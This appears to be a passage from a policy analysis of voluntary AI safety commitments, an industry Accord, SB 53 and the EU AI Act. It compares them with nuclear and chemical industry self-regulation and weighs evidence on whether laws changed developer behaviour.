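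- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The dates let outsiders partly check whether companies are acting on the broad goals. On 1 January a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor. But a company could meet that deadline with an auditor who has not started work, because there is no set date for finishing the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met the January deadline through the assessors they admitted in the autumn, so the other four companies' answers will be better evidence of whether the Accord changes anything.

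Each company also chooses its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Members do not appear to lose any benefits by leaving the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which promised safety frameworks at Seoul, did not sign it.

The government could supply the missing pressure. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force behind the Accord has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Such warnings can work if companies believe them. Nuclear operators had more reason to believe them than AI developers do, because the NRC already had the power to close their plants.

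### Signs of an effect

Several developers revised their safety frameworks in 2025, as the EU's legal duties began and California's approached. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed the pause pledge from the voluntary policy. Anthropic gave other reasons for removing the pledge, but keeping two documents lets a company make ambitious voluntary promises without making them legally enforceable.

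The laws did not lead new companies to adopt frameworks. METR's tracker showed the same six Seoul signatories without one in December 2025 as in March. This is weak evidence against the laws, because California had not yet begun to enforce its law, the Commission had no power to fine anyone, and most of the six were probably too small for SB 53's main duties.

These dates cannot show what caused the changes. In 2026, the attack on Hugging Face came in July, the Commission's powers began in August, companies signed the Accord in September, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced their outside assessors in October and November. Any of the earlier events could have prompted the two companies to use assessors, as could pressure from Congress or their own worries about their models.

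Companies also act before a deadline, so a comparison that starts on the day a law takes effect misses part of the law's influence. And lawmakers copy what companies already do. Leading developers had published frameworks long before California required them, so most of their compliance is not an effect of the law. Timing can be misleading for voluntary programmes too. Pollution fell faster after Responsible Care began, but not because its members had improved.

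A better test would be a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one for workplace inspections, between developers a law covers and similar developers it does not. SB 53's revenue threshold creates such groups, but only a few developers fall near it, and a company below it, such as one with $400 million in revenue, may follow the same rules to reassure customers.

### The case for voluntary measures

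Voluntary measures are faster than legislation. The Accord's first deadline falls 93 days after its signing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. The original proposal did not address those models.

Voluntary programmes are also easier to correct. In 2024, Anthropic could drop a threshold it thought mistaken without asking a legislature. Both laws use computing power to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate, and that measure becomes less reliable as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing. The laws provide for updating it, but officials have to notice the problem and go through a formal process. Companies can abandon good voluntary rules as easily as bad ones, so flexibility is most valuable where outsiders can see each change and the reason for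 it.

Experts from an industry may also ask more of companies than a regulator can. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* quotes a nuclear consultant saying that INPO's oversight goes "well beyond what the NRC does". INPO avoids writing its reports as checklists because it does not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking. A legal duty can encourage that attitude when inspectors find it easier to count documents than to judge whether a safeguard works. A company afraid of its regulator may also tell it less than it would tell industry peers.

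This argument is strongest where a regulator stands behind the voluntary scheme, as the NRC did behind INPO. Voluntary schemes can also inform later laws. Developers had been writing safety frameworks for about two years when California's legislature passed SB 53, so lawmakers could see what a workable framework contained before requiring one.
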